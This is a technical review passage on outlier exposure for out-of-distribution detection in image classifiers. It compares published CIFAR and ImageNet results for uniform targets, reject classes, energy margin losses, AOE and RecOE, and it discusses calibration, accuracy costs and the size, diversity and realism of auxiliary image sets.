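The figures for ordinary training match those in the 2023 benchmark OpenOOD v1.5, so the outlier exposure row probably also dates from 2023. T2FNorm rescales the network's features during training and uses no auxiliary images. It did about as well as outlier exposure on the far outliers for CIFAR-10 and slightly better on those for CIFAR-100. Wan and colleagues tested five training methods that use no auxiliary images, and all five did better than plain outlier exposure on the far outliers for CIFAR-100, with FPR95 values between 51.3% and 53.6%.

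Outlier exposure has a clear advantage on near outliers in the table, but its 30.7% average for CIFAR-100 combines two very different results. The classifier accepted 0.2% of Tiny ImageNet photographs, which share a source with the auxiliary set, and 61.3% of CIFAR-10 photographs. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 76.7%, close to the 75.7% that Hendrycks and colleagues had measured with a different network and auxiliary set. On the same test, AOE reached 76.8%, and VOS, which trains an additional binary classifier to detect outliers, reached 79.1%.

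The far result for CIFAR-100 also depends heavily on the network. Plain outlier exposure accepted 36.3% of far outliers with a Wide ResNet, compared with 54.8% with ResNet-18 and 52.3% with DenseNet. The rate for near outliers was between 30% and 32% with all three. AOE's advantage on far outliers shrank to about one percentage point on the Wide ResNet, so part of its large improvement on ResNet-18 may be specific to ResNet-18.

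The CIFAR-10 classifier is still relatively weak at detecting handwritten digits. Its AUROC was 90.2% on MNIST, compared with 96.6% to 99.6% on the other three far sets. This is consistent with *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, which found a failure on MNIST with the same auxiliary set.

*Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports a larger gap between plain outlier exposure and the best method. It uses Tiny ImageNet as the auxiliary set for a CIFAR-10 classifier and the same FPR95 convention as Wan and colleagues. On average, the maximum softmax probability on an ordinary classifier accepted 52.2% of outliers, outlier exposure accepted 13.8%, and RecOE, the paper's new method, accepted 4.4%. RecOE learns separate patterns of variation for the features of in-distribution and auxiliary images, then checks which pattern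 fits a new image better. The outlier exposure results come from a 2023 paper on another method, DivOE.

Post-hoc methods have improved as well. In the same comparison, the best of them, Mahalanobis++, accepted 19.6% of outliers. It uses no auxiliary images and scores an image by how far its features are from those of the known classes. Plain outlier exposure therefore beat the maximum softmax probability on an ordinary classifier by about 38 percentage points, but beat Mahalanobis++ by only about six.

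Three of the five test sets in this comparison barely help rank the methods that train on outliers. Outlier exposure accepted no images from iSUN, a set of scenes, or from LSUN photographs shrunk to CIFAR size, and only 1.0% of LSUN photographs cropped to that size. The remaining difference between outlier exposure and RecOE comes from Textures, where they accepted 21.8% and 11.3% of images respectively, and from Places365, where they accepted 44.9% and 8.3%.

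### How well do the results agree?

The FPR95 values from 2018 and 2026 count different errors, but the AUROC values can be compared. Wu, Jiang and colleagues also report results with 80 Million Tiny Images, using a larger Wide ResNet, in *Towards In-Distribution Compatible Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023). They do not say which class is positive for their FPR95, which is another reason to rely on AUROC. The table compares CIFAR-10 classifiers after outlier exposure. From left to right, the results are from Hendrycks and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, Wan and colleagues, and *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

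| Test outliers | 80 Million Tiny Images (2018) | 80 Million Tiny Images (2023) | Tiny ImageNet-597 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 97.7% | 98.0% | 97.6% | 96.2% |
| Places365 | 96.2% | 96.6% | 96.6% | 91.8% |
| SVHN | 98.4% | 98.8% | 99.6% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.3% | 93.0% | 90.5% | – |

The first two columns agree to within half a percentage point, which is good evidence that the 2018 CIFAR-10 results are reproducible. The last column is almost five points lower on Places365. Even with the same FPR95 convention, plain outlier exposure accepted 14.5% of Places365 images in the comparison by Wan and colleagues and 44.9% in the other. The two comparisons used different networks, auxiliary sets and training lengths, so the cause is unclear. A new method's improvement over outlier exposure therefore means little unless both methods used the same setup.

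### Does the confidence become more accurate?

Calibration is a stricter requirement than good detection. A calibrated classifier is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. Hendrycks and colleagues measured calibration on equal numbers of in-distribution images and outliers. They counted every prediction on an outlier as wrong, since none of the available classes is correct.

On this mix, a classifier that is 95% accurate on its own classes is right only 47.5% of the time overall. To be calibrated, it needs an average confidence of about 47.5%, with most of the reduction falling on the outliers.

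They sorted the predictions by confidence into bins of about 100, then compared each bin's accuracy with its average confidence. For $n$ predictions in bins $B_1, \dots, B_b$, the root mean square (RMS) calibration error is

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{b} \frac{|B_i|}{n}\left(\text{accuracy}(B_i) - \text{confidence}(B_i)\right)^2}$$

Squaring gives more weight to large gaps. A bin with 90% confidence and 50% accuracy adds 16 times as much to the sum as a bin of the same size with a gap of ten percentage points.

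Both the ordinary classifiers and those trained with outlier exposure received a standard correction called temperature tuning. It divides all logits by a single number, chosen to make confidence more accurate on held-out in-distribution images. With outlier exposure, RMS error fell from 19.4% to 9.3% for CIFAR-10, from 22.3% to 4.8% for SVHN, from 14.7% to 8.2% for CIFAR-100 and from 12.0% to 6.9% for Tiny ImageNet.

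Some error is unavoidable if the confidence is the maximum softmax probability. With ten classes it cannot go below 10%, even for an outlier on which every answer is wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore also rescaled it so that a uniform prediction has a confidence of zero:

$$\frac{p_{\max} - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

Rescaling the classifiers trained with outlier exposure reduced the error further, to 6.7% for CIFAR-10 and 3.0% for SVHN. It made almost no difference for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, where the minimum confidence is already 1% or less. Without outlier exposure, rescaling only reduced the CIFAR-10 classifier's error from 19.4% to 17.8%, so most of the improvement came from outlier exposure.

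These results apply to a stream in which half the images are outliers. If outliers are rare, ordinary temperature tuning leaves less error for outlier exposure to correct.

### The cost in classification accuracy

On standard CIFAR test images, plain outlier exposure usually costs less than half a percentage point of accuracy:

| Classifier and training | Without outlier exposure | With outlier exposure |
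|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet, fine-tuned on 80 Million Tiny Images | 95.11% | 95.23% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet, from scratch on 80 Million Tiny Images | 95.11% | 94.88% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet, from scratch on 80 Million Tiny Images | 76.01% | 75.82% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet, fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet | 94.84% | 94.51% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet-597 | 95.06% | 94.63% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet-597 | 77.25% | 76.84% |

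The first three rows are from Wu and colleagues, the fourth is from *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, and the last two are from Wan and colleagues. Most of the changes are too small to mean much individually. In the ResNet-18 results, the standard deviation of accuracy between runs was 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points. But five of the six changes are losses, so a small loss of accuracy is likely.

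Outlier exposure may reduce accuracy more than standard test images show. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* found the drop of more than 10% on images with a changed appearance using ResNet-18 and Tiny ImageNet-597. In the table, the same combination lost only about 0.4 percentage points on standard CIFAR-10 images. The paper attributes the larger drop to training the classifier to be uncertain over such a wide range of inputs. A dog in an unusual style may share features with the auxiliary images that the classifier has learned to respond to with a flat prediction. The result comes from a single pair of classifiers, so it is a reason to test for this problem but not a reliable estimate of its usual size.

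Wu and colleagues propose three reasons why the outlier term can interfere with classification:

- Contradictory gradients: the outlier term raises the logit of every class whose probability is below $1/k$, although the auxiliary image belongs to none of them. Ordinary training only ever raises the logit of the correct class.
- False likelihood: the logit for a class measures how far an image's features lie to one side of a flat boundary, and not how close they are to typical examples of the class. An outlier far from all the known examples can therefore have a large logit.
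- Distribution shift: the uniform target pulls the features of auxiliary images toward the middle of the feature space, between the known classes. On the way they can mix with the features of labelled images, and the network then has to make opposite predictions for similar features.

Their own method, ICE, measures the distance to a learned centre for each class and pushes auxiliary images away from the nearest centre. Trained from scratch, it reached 96.38% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 77.74% on CIFAR-100, 1.3 and 1.7 percentage points higher than without auxiliary images. The auxiliary images can therefore improve classification, at least under a different loss.

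Another experiment on CIFAR-10 suggests that the contradictory gradients matter most for accuracy. Wu and colleagues kept the ordinary last layer but used a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so an auxiliary image lowers every logit. This avoids only the first of the three problems, and accuracy still reached 95.81%, almost one percentage point higher than plain outlier exposure trained from scratch.

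## Is a uniform prediction the best target for the auxiliary images?

Auxiliary images can train a network to detect outliers without a uniform target. One option is to give each class its own yes-or-no output. The outputs' probabilities do not have to add up to 100%, so training on an auxiliary image can lower all of them at once. When Hendrycks and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, the average AUROC rose from 88.8% to 97.1%, slightly below the 97.8% from a softmax classifier with the uniform target. They also tried a reject class, an extra output for images that belong to none of the known classes. They concluded that neither version was as good as the softmax classifier, but gave no figures for the reject class.

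### A reject class or a confidence output

A classifier with a reject class has $k+1$ outputs, and training treats every auxiliary image as an example of class $k+1$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\left[-\ln f_y(x)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{aux}}\left[-\ln f_{k+1}(x')\right]$$

The ideal predictions are

$$f_{k+1}(x) = 1 - \pi(x), \qquad f_y(x) = \pi(x)\, p(y \mid x)$$

where $\pi(x)$ is again the probability that $x$ is in-distribution and not auxiliary. This separates two kinds of doubt that the uniform target mixes. In the euro coin example of Bitterwolf and colleagues, the reject class gets almost no probability for the side that all countries share, and almost 100% for a poker chip.

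Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection*, recommend a reject class for a different reason. They argue that a classifier trained toward uniform predictions can still be arbitrarily confident about outliers far from its labelled data. Adding a reject class does not guarantee a solution, because the theorem about ReLU networks still applies. Far from the data, confidence in one of the $k+1$ outputs approaches 100%, which is harmless only if that output is the reject class.

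Another design keeps the $k$ class outputs and adds a separate confidence output $b(x)$ between 0 and 1. Terrance DeVries and Graham Taylor developed it for training without outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned it by adding this term to the loss:

$$0.5\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{aux}}\left[\ln b(x')\right]$$

The term falls without limit as $b(x')$ approaches zero, and it sets no target for the class probabilities. This detector's FPR95, with outliers as the positive class, fell from 38.7% to 20.8% for CIFAR-10 and from 66.9% to 20.1% for Tiny ImageNet. Training with the uniform target gave 9.5% and 14.0%, but the starting classifiers were different, so the gap can't be attributed to the losses alone.

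### The energy margin loss

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use a score called the energy:

$$E(x) = -\ln\left(e^{l_1} + \dots + e^{l_k}\right)$$

Large logits give a low energy. Unlike the softmax probabilities, the energy changes when every logit rises by the same amount, so it keeps information that the softmax discards. In one example, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier gave its top class a probability of 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 for an image of a house number. The energies were −11.19 and −7.11, respectively.

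The energy works as a post-hoc method, but Liu and colleagues also train the network to widen the gap. They add the following loss, with a weight of 0.1, to the ordinary classification loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\left[\max(0, E(x) - m_{\text{in}})^2\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{aux}}\left[\max(0, m_{\text{out}} - E(x'))^2\right]$$

For CIFAR-10, $m_{\text{in}} = -23$ and $m_{\text{out}} = -5$, so a labelled image adds to the loss if its energy is above −23, and an auxiliary image adds to it if its energy is below −5. Before weighting, a labelled image with an energy of −11.19 would add 139, and an auxiliary image with an energy of −7.11 would add 4.5.

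Bitterwolf and colleagues proved that the ideal network under this loss keeps the class probabilities of an ordinary classifier. Its energy is

$$E(x) = m_{\text{out}} - \pi(x)\left(m_{\text{out}} - m_{\text{in}}\right)$$

with equal weight on the two collections in $\pi(x)$. A school bus in the auxiliary set can thus keep a high probability for "truck", provided that its logits are small enough overall.

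Liu and colleagues compared this loss with the uniform target using 80 Million Tiny Images and the same training settings. At a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images, this loss reduced the average share of outliers accepted from 8.5% to 3.3% for CIFAR-10 and from 58.1% to 47.6% for CIFAR-100. These figures come from one fine-tuning run per classifier. More than half of the CIFAR-100 improvement came from house numbers, where the share fell from 65.9% to 29.0%. On each of the other five test sets, it fell by between four and seven percentage points.

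The averages also leave out the near outliers that are hardest to detect. With CIFAR-100 images as outliers, the CIFAR-10 classifier trained with the energy loss had an AUROC of 94%, hardly better than the 93.3% that Hendrycks and colleagues reported for the uniform target.

In *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Wu, Ye and colleagues (2024) replace the margin loss with an "energy-barrier" loss. They also replace the collected outliers with simple transformations of existing images.

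### Different losses on the same images

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested most of these alternatives with OpenImages as the auxiliary set. They also included their network with a separate output for $\pi(x)$, trained with binary cross-entropy. The table shows the share of outliers accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution images. "Near" outliers come from the other CIFAR dataset.

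| Training and score | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, average | CIFAR-100, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, maximum softmax probability | 53.0% | 60.4% | 67.6% | 80.6% |
| Uniform target, maximum softmax probability | 15.2% | 54.1% | 35.0% | 84.6% |
| Reject class, probability of that class | 18.8% | 72.0% | 31.1% | 93.9% |
| Reject class, largest known-class probability | 16.5% | 55.2% | 33.3% | 84.5% |
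| Separate output alone | 19.6% | 77.5% | 31.9% | 95.3% |
| Separate output times largest class probability | 16.0% | 58.8% | 33.0% | 82.7% |
| Energy margin loss, energy | 18.6% | 65.6% | 35.9% | 92.8% |

All the methods that use auxiliary images are within five percentage points of each other on average, but the choice of score makes a larger difference on near outliers. A network with a reject class accepted 72.0% of CIFAR-100 images when scored by that class's probability, but only 55.2% when scored by its largest known-class probability. The second score also reflects how well an image fits any single class, which helps with unfamiliar objects that look broadly like the labelled data. If Hendrycks and colleagues scored their reject class by its own probability, that could explain their poor result.

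The energy row is not fully comparable with the others, because Bitterwolf and colleagues fine-tuned that network for ten epochs and trained the others from scratch. The fine-tuned network also classified CIFAR-100 less accurately, at 73.5% compared with 77.2% for the network trained with the uniform target. Liu and colleagues found almost no such loss of accuracy.

One practical advantage of the separate output is that it can learn from unlabelled in-distribution images. It did better than outlier exposure when only 10% of the training images kept their labels.

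### Labels that keep the resemblance to known classes

Wan and colleagues object that a uniform target discards useful information. A school bus looks more like a truck than like a cat, but the target gives "truck" and "cat" the same probability. They argue that this "over-softening" leaves a smaller margin between in-distribution images and outliers.

Their theorem concerns the gap between the two largest logits. Let $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and $\mu_{\text{out}}$ be the average gaps for in-distribution images and outliers, and let $v$ be the variance of the gap for outliers. The margin $\Delta$ is the average maximum softmax probability on in-distribution images minus the average on outliers. The theorem gives an upper bound:

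$$\Delta \le \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\mu_{\text{in}}}} - g - \frac{g(1-g)}{2}\,v + R, \qquad g = \frac{1}{1 + (k-1)e^{-\mu_{\text{out}}}}$$

where $R$ collects the remaining terms of the approximation. Wan and colleagues read this as a trade-off: reducing the outlier gap at first raises the bound by lowering $g$, but reducing it too far lowers the bound through the variance term.

The formula does not contain such a trade-off. With ten classes, reducing $\mu_{\text{out}}$ from 2.2 to 0 lowers $g$ from 0.5 to 0.1 and the factor in front of $v$ from 0.125 to 0.045. A perfectly uniform prediction on every outlier also makes $v$ zero. Leaving $R$ aside, uniform predictions therefore give the highest bound for any given $\mu_{\text{in}}$. The argument could still work if flattening the predictions on school buses also made the network less sure about real trucks, but the theorem does not include that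 effect, so the case for AOE depends on its experiments.

AOE replaces the uniform target with a softened copy of the network's own prediction:

$$q_j = \frac{e^{l_j/T}}{e^{l_1/T} + \dots + e^{l_k/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ controls the softening. Suppose the logit for "truck" is 3 and the other nine are 0, which gives "truck" a probability of 69%. With $T = 2$, the target for "truck" is 33% and the target for each other class is 7.4%. The first training step shrinks the gap between the "truck" logit and the others by about 60% as much as it would with a uniform target.

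But the target changes with the prediction. For any fixed $T$ above 1, softening changes every prediction except a uniform one, so repeated steps on the same image would still end in a uniform prediction. AOE mainly slows this flattening and keeps the classes in the same order along the way.

The network learns $T$ during training, within a range of 1 to 10. One loss term pulls the softened prediction toward uniform, and another pulls the original and softened predictions together. In the version with the best overall results, both terms also update the network's weights, so a uniform target is still part of the loss.

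Wan and colleagues also tested random labels and a fixed temperature. This table adds them to the earlier ResNet-18 results, again as the share of outliers accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images:

| Target for auxiliary images | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 19.8% | 13.1% | 30.7% | 54.8% |
| One random class | 20.5% | 15.5% | 31.0% | 51.2% |
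| Random soft label | 19.2% | 14.0% | 30.4% | 50.2% |
| Softened prediction, $T = 4.5$ | 18.7% | 11.4% | 31.9% | 46.3% |
| AOE, learned temperature | 17.4% | 10.6% | 30.1% | 46.1% |

AOE does better than the uniform target in every column, but the results with random labels are a reason to be cautious about these gains. Random classes should have the same average effect as a uniform target, but their results differ by 2.3 percentage points on far outliers for CIFAR-10 and by 3.6 points, in the other direction, for CIFAR-100. AOE's gains on CIFAR-10 are similar in size to these differences. Its gain of 8.7 points on far outliers for CIFAR-100 is more convincing, but random soft labels, which contain no information about resemblance, achieve about half of it.

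On ImageNet-200, a set of 200 ImageNet-1K classes, AOE used the other 800 classes as its auxiliary set. The share of outliers accepted fell from 52.6% to 50.8% for near outliers and from 35.2% to 33.1% for far ones.

Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their labels help most when auxiliary images partly resemble the known classes. For images unlike any known class, the softened predictions approach uniform and the advantage over outlier exposure shrinks. In their examples, the target for a school bus gives "truck" a relatively high probability, while the target for an apron is spread much more evenly across the known classes.

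### Separate subspaces for the features

*Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* proposes RecOE, a method that sets no target for the class probabilities of auxiliary images. It works instead with the features, the numbers that the network computes just before the logits. Training learns one set of directions that describes how in-distribution features vary and another for auxiliary features. Each set spans a subspace and contains 64 directions for CIFAR-10.

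For a new image, RecOE scales the feature vector to length 1 and subtracts the average for the collection in question. It then projects the resulting vector $z$ onto the subspace and measures what is lost:

$$E_j(x) = \left\lVert z_j - U_j U_j^{\top} z_j \right\rVert^2$$

The subscript $j$ stands for the in-distribution or auxiliary collection, and the columns of $U_j$ are its directions. The score is $E_{\text{aux}}(x) - E_{\text{in}}(x)$, and an image with a low score is likely an outlier. For example, suppose the vector is (0.8, 0.6), the in-distribution subspace is the first axis, and the auxiliary subspace is the second. Ignoring the averages, $E_{\text{in}} = 0.6^2 = 0.36$ and $E_{\text{aux}} = 0.8^2 = 0.64$. The score is 0.28, so the vector fits the in-distribution subspace better.

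The training loss adds several terms to the ordinary classification loss. One term reduces each collection's error in its own subspace, and another penalises a small error in the opposite subspace. A third, weaker term penalises directions that the two subspaces share. On CIFAR-10, removing the second term raised the share of outliers that were accepted from 4.4% to 29.2%, while removing the third raised it only to 4.8%.

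RecOE's gain over plain outlier exposure was larger, in percentage points, on ImageNet-1K than on CIFAR-10. With a version of the larger ImageNet-21K as the auxiliary set, RecOE reduced the share of outliers accepted from 61.9% to 36.3% and raised the AUROC from 81.6% to 91.1%. Much of this gain remained when the whole classifier was frozen and only the two subspaces were learned. In that setting RecOE accepted 46.8% of outliers, about 15 points fewer than plain outlier exposure.

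The advantage was less clear when the labelled images came from 100 ImageNet-1K classes and the auxiliary images came from 800. Compared with outlier exposure, RecOE lowered the share of outliers accepted from 69.2% to 63.6%, but it also lowered AUROC from 85.8% to 80.8%.

### Does the loss matter more than the images?

Results for the energy loss on CIFAR-10 show how much the answer depends on the auxiliary set. The first two rows below use the same five test sets, and the third uses the more varied tests of Bitterwolf and colleagues. Each figure is the share of outliers accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution images.

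| Auxiliary set | Source | Uniform target | Energy margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 Million Tiny Images | Liu and colleagues | 9.4% | 3.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* | 13.8% | 18.2% |
| OpenImages | Bitterwolf and colleagues | 15.2% | 18.6% |

The energy loss has the lower error in the first row and the higher error in the other two. Its error changes by about 14 percentage points between the first two rows, while the two losses differ by only four to six points within each row. Other training details also differ between the sources, so the auxiliary set may not account for the whole change. Still, a ranking of losses from one auxiliary set does not reliably predict the ranking with another.

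Poor auxiliary images can worsen outlier detection by more than most changes to the loss improve it. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier toward uniform predictions on artificially generated images, and it wrongly flagged 37.3% of in-distribution images when catching 95% of outliers. Fine-tuning the same network on real images reduced this to 11.8%. RecOE's gain on ImageNet-1K is similar in size, but it comes from changing the score as well as the loss. For a classifier that keeps its usual outputs and scores, the choice of auxiliary images is likely to matter more than the exact target.

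## What makes a set of auxiliary images useful?

Hendrycks and colleagues chose large, varied sets of real images as auxiliary data. They also tried smaller, narrower and artificial sets, and tested whether outliers that are hard to distinguish from the classifier's own classes are more useful. Variety mattered much more than size.

### Size

A useful auxiliary set can be far smaller than 80 Million Tiny Images. Hendrycks and colleagues often used only about 1% of that collection, and cutting the set to 50,000 images made detection only negligibly worse. At the batch sizes given earlier, the network would train on each of those images about 20 times in ten epochs, so training does not seem to require a new outlier at every step.

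In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, Yao, Han and colleagues (2024) found the same for CIFAR-100 classifiers. Their auxiliary set was a version of ImageNet with small images in 1,000 categories. When they removed images but kept all the categories, the methods they tested gave fairly stable results.

Similar evidence comes from object detectors, which locate and name the objects in a photograph. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) paints artificial outlier objects into training photographs. With the number of photographs fixed at 10,702, using a quarter of the outliers gave most of the improvement in outlier detection, without measurably worsening the detection of known objects. Using more outliers improved outlier detection further, but made the detector slightly worse at detecting known objects.

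### Can a handful of images be enough?

*Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2021) and *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022) report good results with a few hundred auxiliary images or fewer, but on a different task, in which the detector has a single normal class. In their main test, one CIFAR-10 class, such as "automobile", is normal, and the other nine are the test outliers. The detector can be an ordinary binary classifier that learns to separate automobiles from auxiliary images, so it has no class probabilities to make uniform.

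With the full auxiliary set, the binary classifier reached an average AUROC of 96.1% on CIFAR-10 and 97.7% on a similar test with 30 ImageNet classes. On the ImageNet test, Ruff and colleagues needed only 64 auxiliary images to beat the best earlier method, which had scored 85.7%. By the time Liznerski and colleagues published their paper, a newer method without auxiliary images had raised the record to 91.6%, and they needed about 256 auxiliary images to beat it.

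They also searched for the best and worst single auxiliary image for each of ten ImageNet classes. With a detector that pulls the features of normal images toward a central point and pushes outliers away from it, the best images gave an average AUROC of 79.3% and the worst gave 39.2%, which is worse than guessing. One ideal image worked about as well as 32 random ones. However, the search chose each image by its results on the test outliers, so although one photograph can be this informative, nobody could have picked it without knowing those outliers.

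So few auxiliary images would probably not be enough for a classifier with ten or 100 classes. When only automobiles are normal, the network may need just a few photographs of other things to learn what distinguishes automobiles. This is harder to learn when the normal images are varied. Liznerski and colleagues tested this by reversing the task, so that nine CIFAR-10 classes were normal and the tenth was the outlier. The detectors then needed more auxiliary images to do well, and their results were slightly worse even with the full set.

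The reversed task is closer to outlier exposure, but the detector still does not use the labels of the normal classes, which matters for near outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a network only to tell CIFAR-10 from OpenImages, and it accepted most CIFAR-100 images as normal despite its very large auxiliary set. The result with 50,000 images is a better guide for a classifier trained by outlier exposure than the results with 64 or 256.

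For some tasks, random photographs help little, however many are used. A network learns little about what a defective screw looks like from photographs of cats and trucks, for example. Liznerski and colleagues tested random photographs on textures and on MVTec-AD, a collection of photographs of manufactured items with and without defects. The number of auxiliary images made little difference, especially on MVTec-AD. Even with a full ImageNet collection, the AUROC for defects was only 66% to 70%, compared with about 99% for a specialised method.

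Liznerski and colleagues also reached 98.5% on the CIFAR-10 test without auxiliary images. They used CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts, to judge whether a picture matched the name of the normal class better than the phrase "a photo of something". CLIP had already learned from a wide variety of images, which may be why it didn't need an auxiliary set. Fine-tuning it with auxiliary images still raised the result to 99.6%.

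### Diversity

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the effect of diversity by limiting a CIFAR-10 classifier's auxiliary images to some of the CIFAR-100 classes. The table shows the average AUPR with outliers as the positive class. The first and last rows are from their main experiment.

| Auxiliary set | Average AUPR |
|---|---|
| None | 59.2% |
| 10 CIFAR-100 classes | 78.5% |
| 30 CIFAR-100 classes | 85.1% |
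| 50 CIFAR-100 classes | 85.3% |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 90.5% |

Ten classes provide more than half of the total improvement, and the benefit levels off after 30. The experiment does not fully separate the effect of diversity from that of size. Each CIFAR-100 class has 500 training images, so going from 10 to 30 classes also increases the number of images from 5,000 to 15,000.

However, size cannot explain the gap between the last two rows. Adding the remaining CIFAR-100 classes, for a total of 50,000 images, barely improved the result. Using 50,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images was almost as good as using the much larger supply. For a fixed number of images, the broader source therefore seems to be better by about five percentage points.

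Yao and colleagues tested the number and variety of images separately. Reducing the number alone made little difference. But when they kept a tenth of their ImageNet images and drew them from fewer and fewer categories, detection became significantly worse for every method they tested. *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation* (2023) also found higher error with less varied auxiliary images.

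Even a very narrow set can help when there is only one normal class. Ruff and colleagues trained a network to tell automobiles from beavers, and it became competitive at detecting things that are not automobiles, although the test outliers included no beavers. Adding more auxiliary classes further improved average performance.

A narrow auxiliary set can be almost useless when there are many known classes. A CIFAR-100 classifier with CIFAR-10 as its auxiliary set hardly improved on ordinary training. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so size was not the problem. A lack of diversity may be only part of the explanation, because ten CIFAR-100 classes, with only 5,000 images, helped the CIFAR-10 classifier a great deal. The CIFAR-100 classifier has more classes to recognise, and some of them closely resemble the auxiliary images. Training it to be unsure about CIFAR-10 trucks may conflict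 with training it to recognise pickup trucks.

### Why diversity should help

Yao and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for diversity. They treat detection as a yes-or-no decision and derive an upper limit on a detector's error at test time. One part of this limit comes from the difference between the auxiliary images and the outliers that the detector will meet later:

$$\sup_{h \in \mathcal{H}_{\text{aux}}} \epsilon(h, h^*)$$

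Here $\mathcal{H}_{\text{aux}}$ is the set of detectors with the lowest possible error on in-distribution and auxiliary images, and $h^*$ is an ideal detector for the test images. The function $\epsilon$ gives the share of test images on which two detectors disagree, and $\sup$ denotes the worst case. The term therefore measures how badly a detector could do at test time even if its training error is as low as possible.

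Suppose there are four equally common kinds of outlier: beavers, houses, digits and textures. If the auxiliary set contains only beavers, a detector can be perfect in training and still miss the other three kinds, which make up 75% of outliers. Adding houses rules out the detectors that miss houses, so the worst case falls to 50%. In general, enlarging the auxiliary set can only remove detectors from $\mathcal{H}_{\text{aux}}$, so the worst remaining detector cannot miss more outliers than the worst one did before.

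The argument depends on several assumptions:

- Every auxiliary image is a true outlier, so there is no contamination.
- The more diverse set contains everything in the less diverse one. The theorem cannot rank two collections that merely overlap, such as CIFAR-100 and a set of scenes.
- Some detector of the kind considered can get everything right. A more limited network might have to give up some accuracy on beavers to handle houses, and the argument would no longer hold.
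- Training succeeds well enough for the other parts of the limit to stay small or constant.

Even then, the theorem only shows that the upper limit on the error does not rise, so the actual error could stay the same or even increase. The worst case is also very pessimistic. It assumes that learning about beavers does not help with houses, yet in the experiment by Ruff and colleagues, training on beavers alone produced a useful detector for other outliers. The theory explains why gaps in the auxiliary set are risky, but not why networks often generalise well across them.

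Yao and colleagues illustrate the risk with a two-dimensional toy problem that has three known classes. A network trained with auxiliary points from ten clusters detected only some of the surrounding outliers, while one trained with points from 1,000 clusters did better. Their method mixes pairs of auxiliary images to add variety to a fixed set.

### Realism

The simplest artificial outliers are distorted training images. Hendrycks and colleagues made an auxiliary set by adding noise to in-distribution images. The classifier quickly learned to recognise the noise pattern but did not get better at detecting new outliers. A noisy photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so only the noise justifies a uniform prediction.

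They had more success with the generative adversarial network (GAN) of Lee and colleagues, which they did not retune for each set of test outliers. They then fine-tuned the resulting classifier on real images. In this table, FPR95 is calculated with outliers as the positive class.

| Training | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-100, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 32.3% | 88.1% | 66.6% | 67.2% |
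| With GAN images | 37.3% | 89.6% | 66.2% | 69.3% |
| With GAN images, then real ones | 11.8% | 97.2% | 49.0% | 77.9% |

The GAN images slightly improved the overall ranking but made the CIFAR-10 detector worse at the strict threshold. Adding real images greatly improved both measures. The last row includes both kinds of training, so it shows what real images add but not how well they would work alone. The GAN was also an early model, and Hendrycks and colleagues did not test it on Tiny ImageNet or Places365 because it could not reliably generate such images.

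An experiment with blurring suggests that real images are useful partly because of their fine detail. Ruff and colleagues blurred the 64 auxiliary images in their ImageNet test, and even slight blurring sharply reduced the AUROC. They found a similar decline for CIFAR-10. They argue that a natural photograph contains informative features at many scales, from overall shape to fine texture, so each image provides many examples of what an outlier can look like. But blur, like noise, is also an easy cue, and the experiment does not rule out that the network simply learned to treat blurred images as outliers.

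### Have newer synthetic outliers caught up?

Synthetic outliers now match or beat particular sets of real images in some tests, but it is less clear that the synthetic images themselves are as good as real ones. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) compares Dream-OOD, which uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to make outliers, to the cleaned set of 300,000 real images. At a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images, a CIFAR-100 classifier trained with 100,000 generated images accepted 40.3% of outliers, compared with 54.3% for one trained with the real images. The real images gave a higher AUROC, 91.3% against 90.2%. Dream-OOD still depends on real data, because Stable Diffusion learned from an enormous number of real images.

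*Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection* (Regmi, 2024) uses only the labelled images. For CIFAR-100, its method, ASCOOD, shuffles the 10% of pixels that most affect the correct class's logit, then trains the network toward a uniform prediction on the result. When set to catch 95% of outliers, the detector wrongly flagged an average of 29.9% of in-distribution images across five test sets, compared with 46.8% for outlier exposure with Tiny ImageNet. More than half of this difference comes from one test set, the iSUN scenes.

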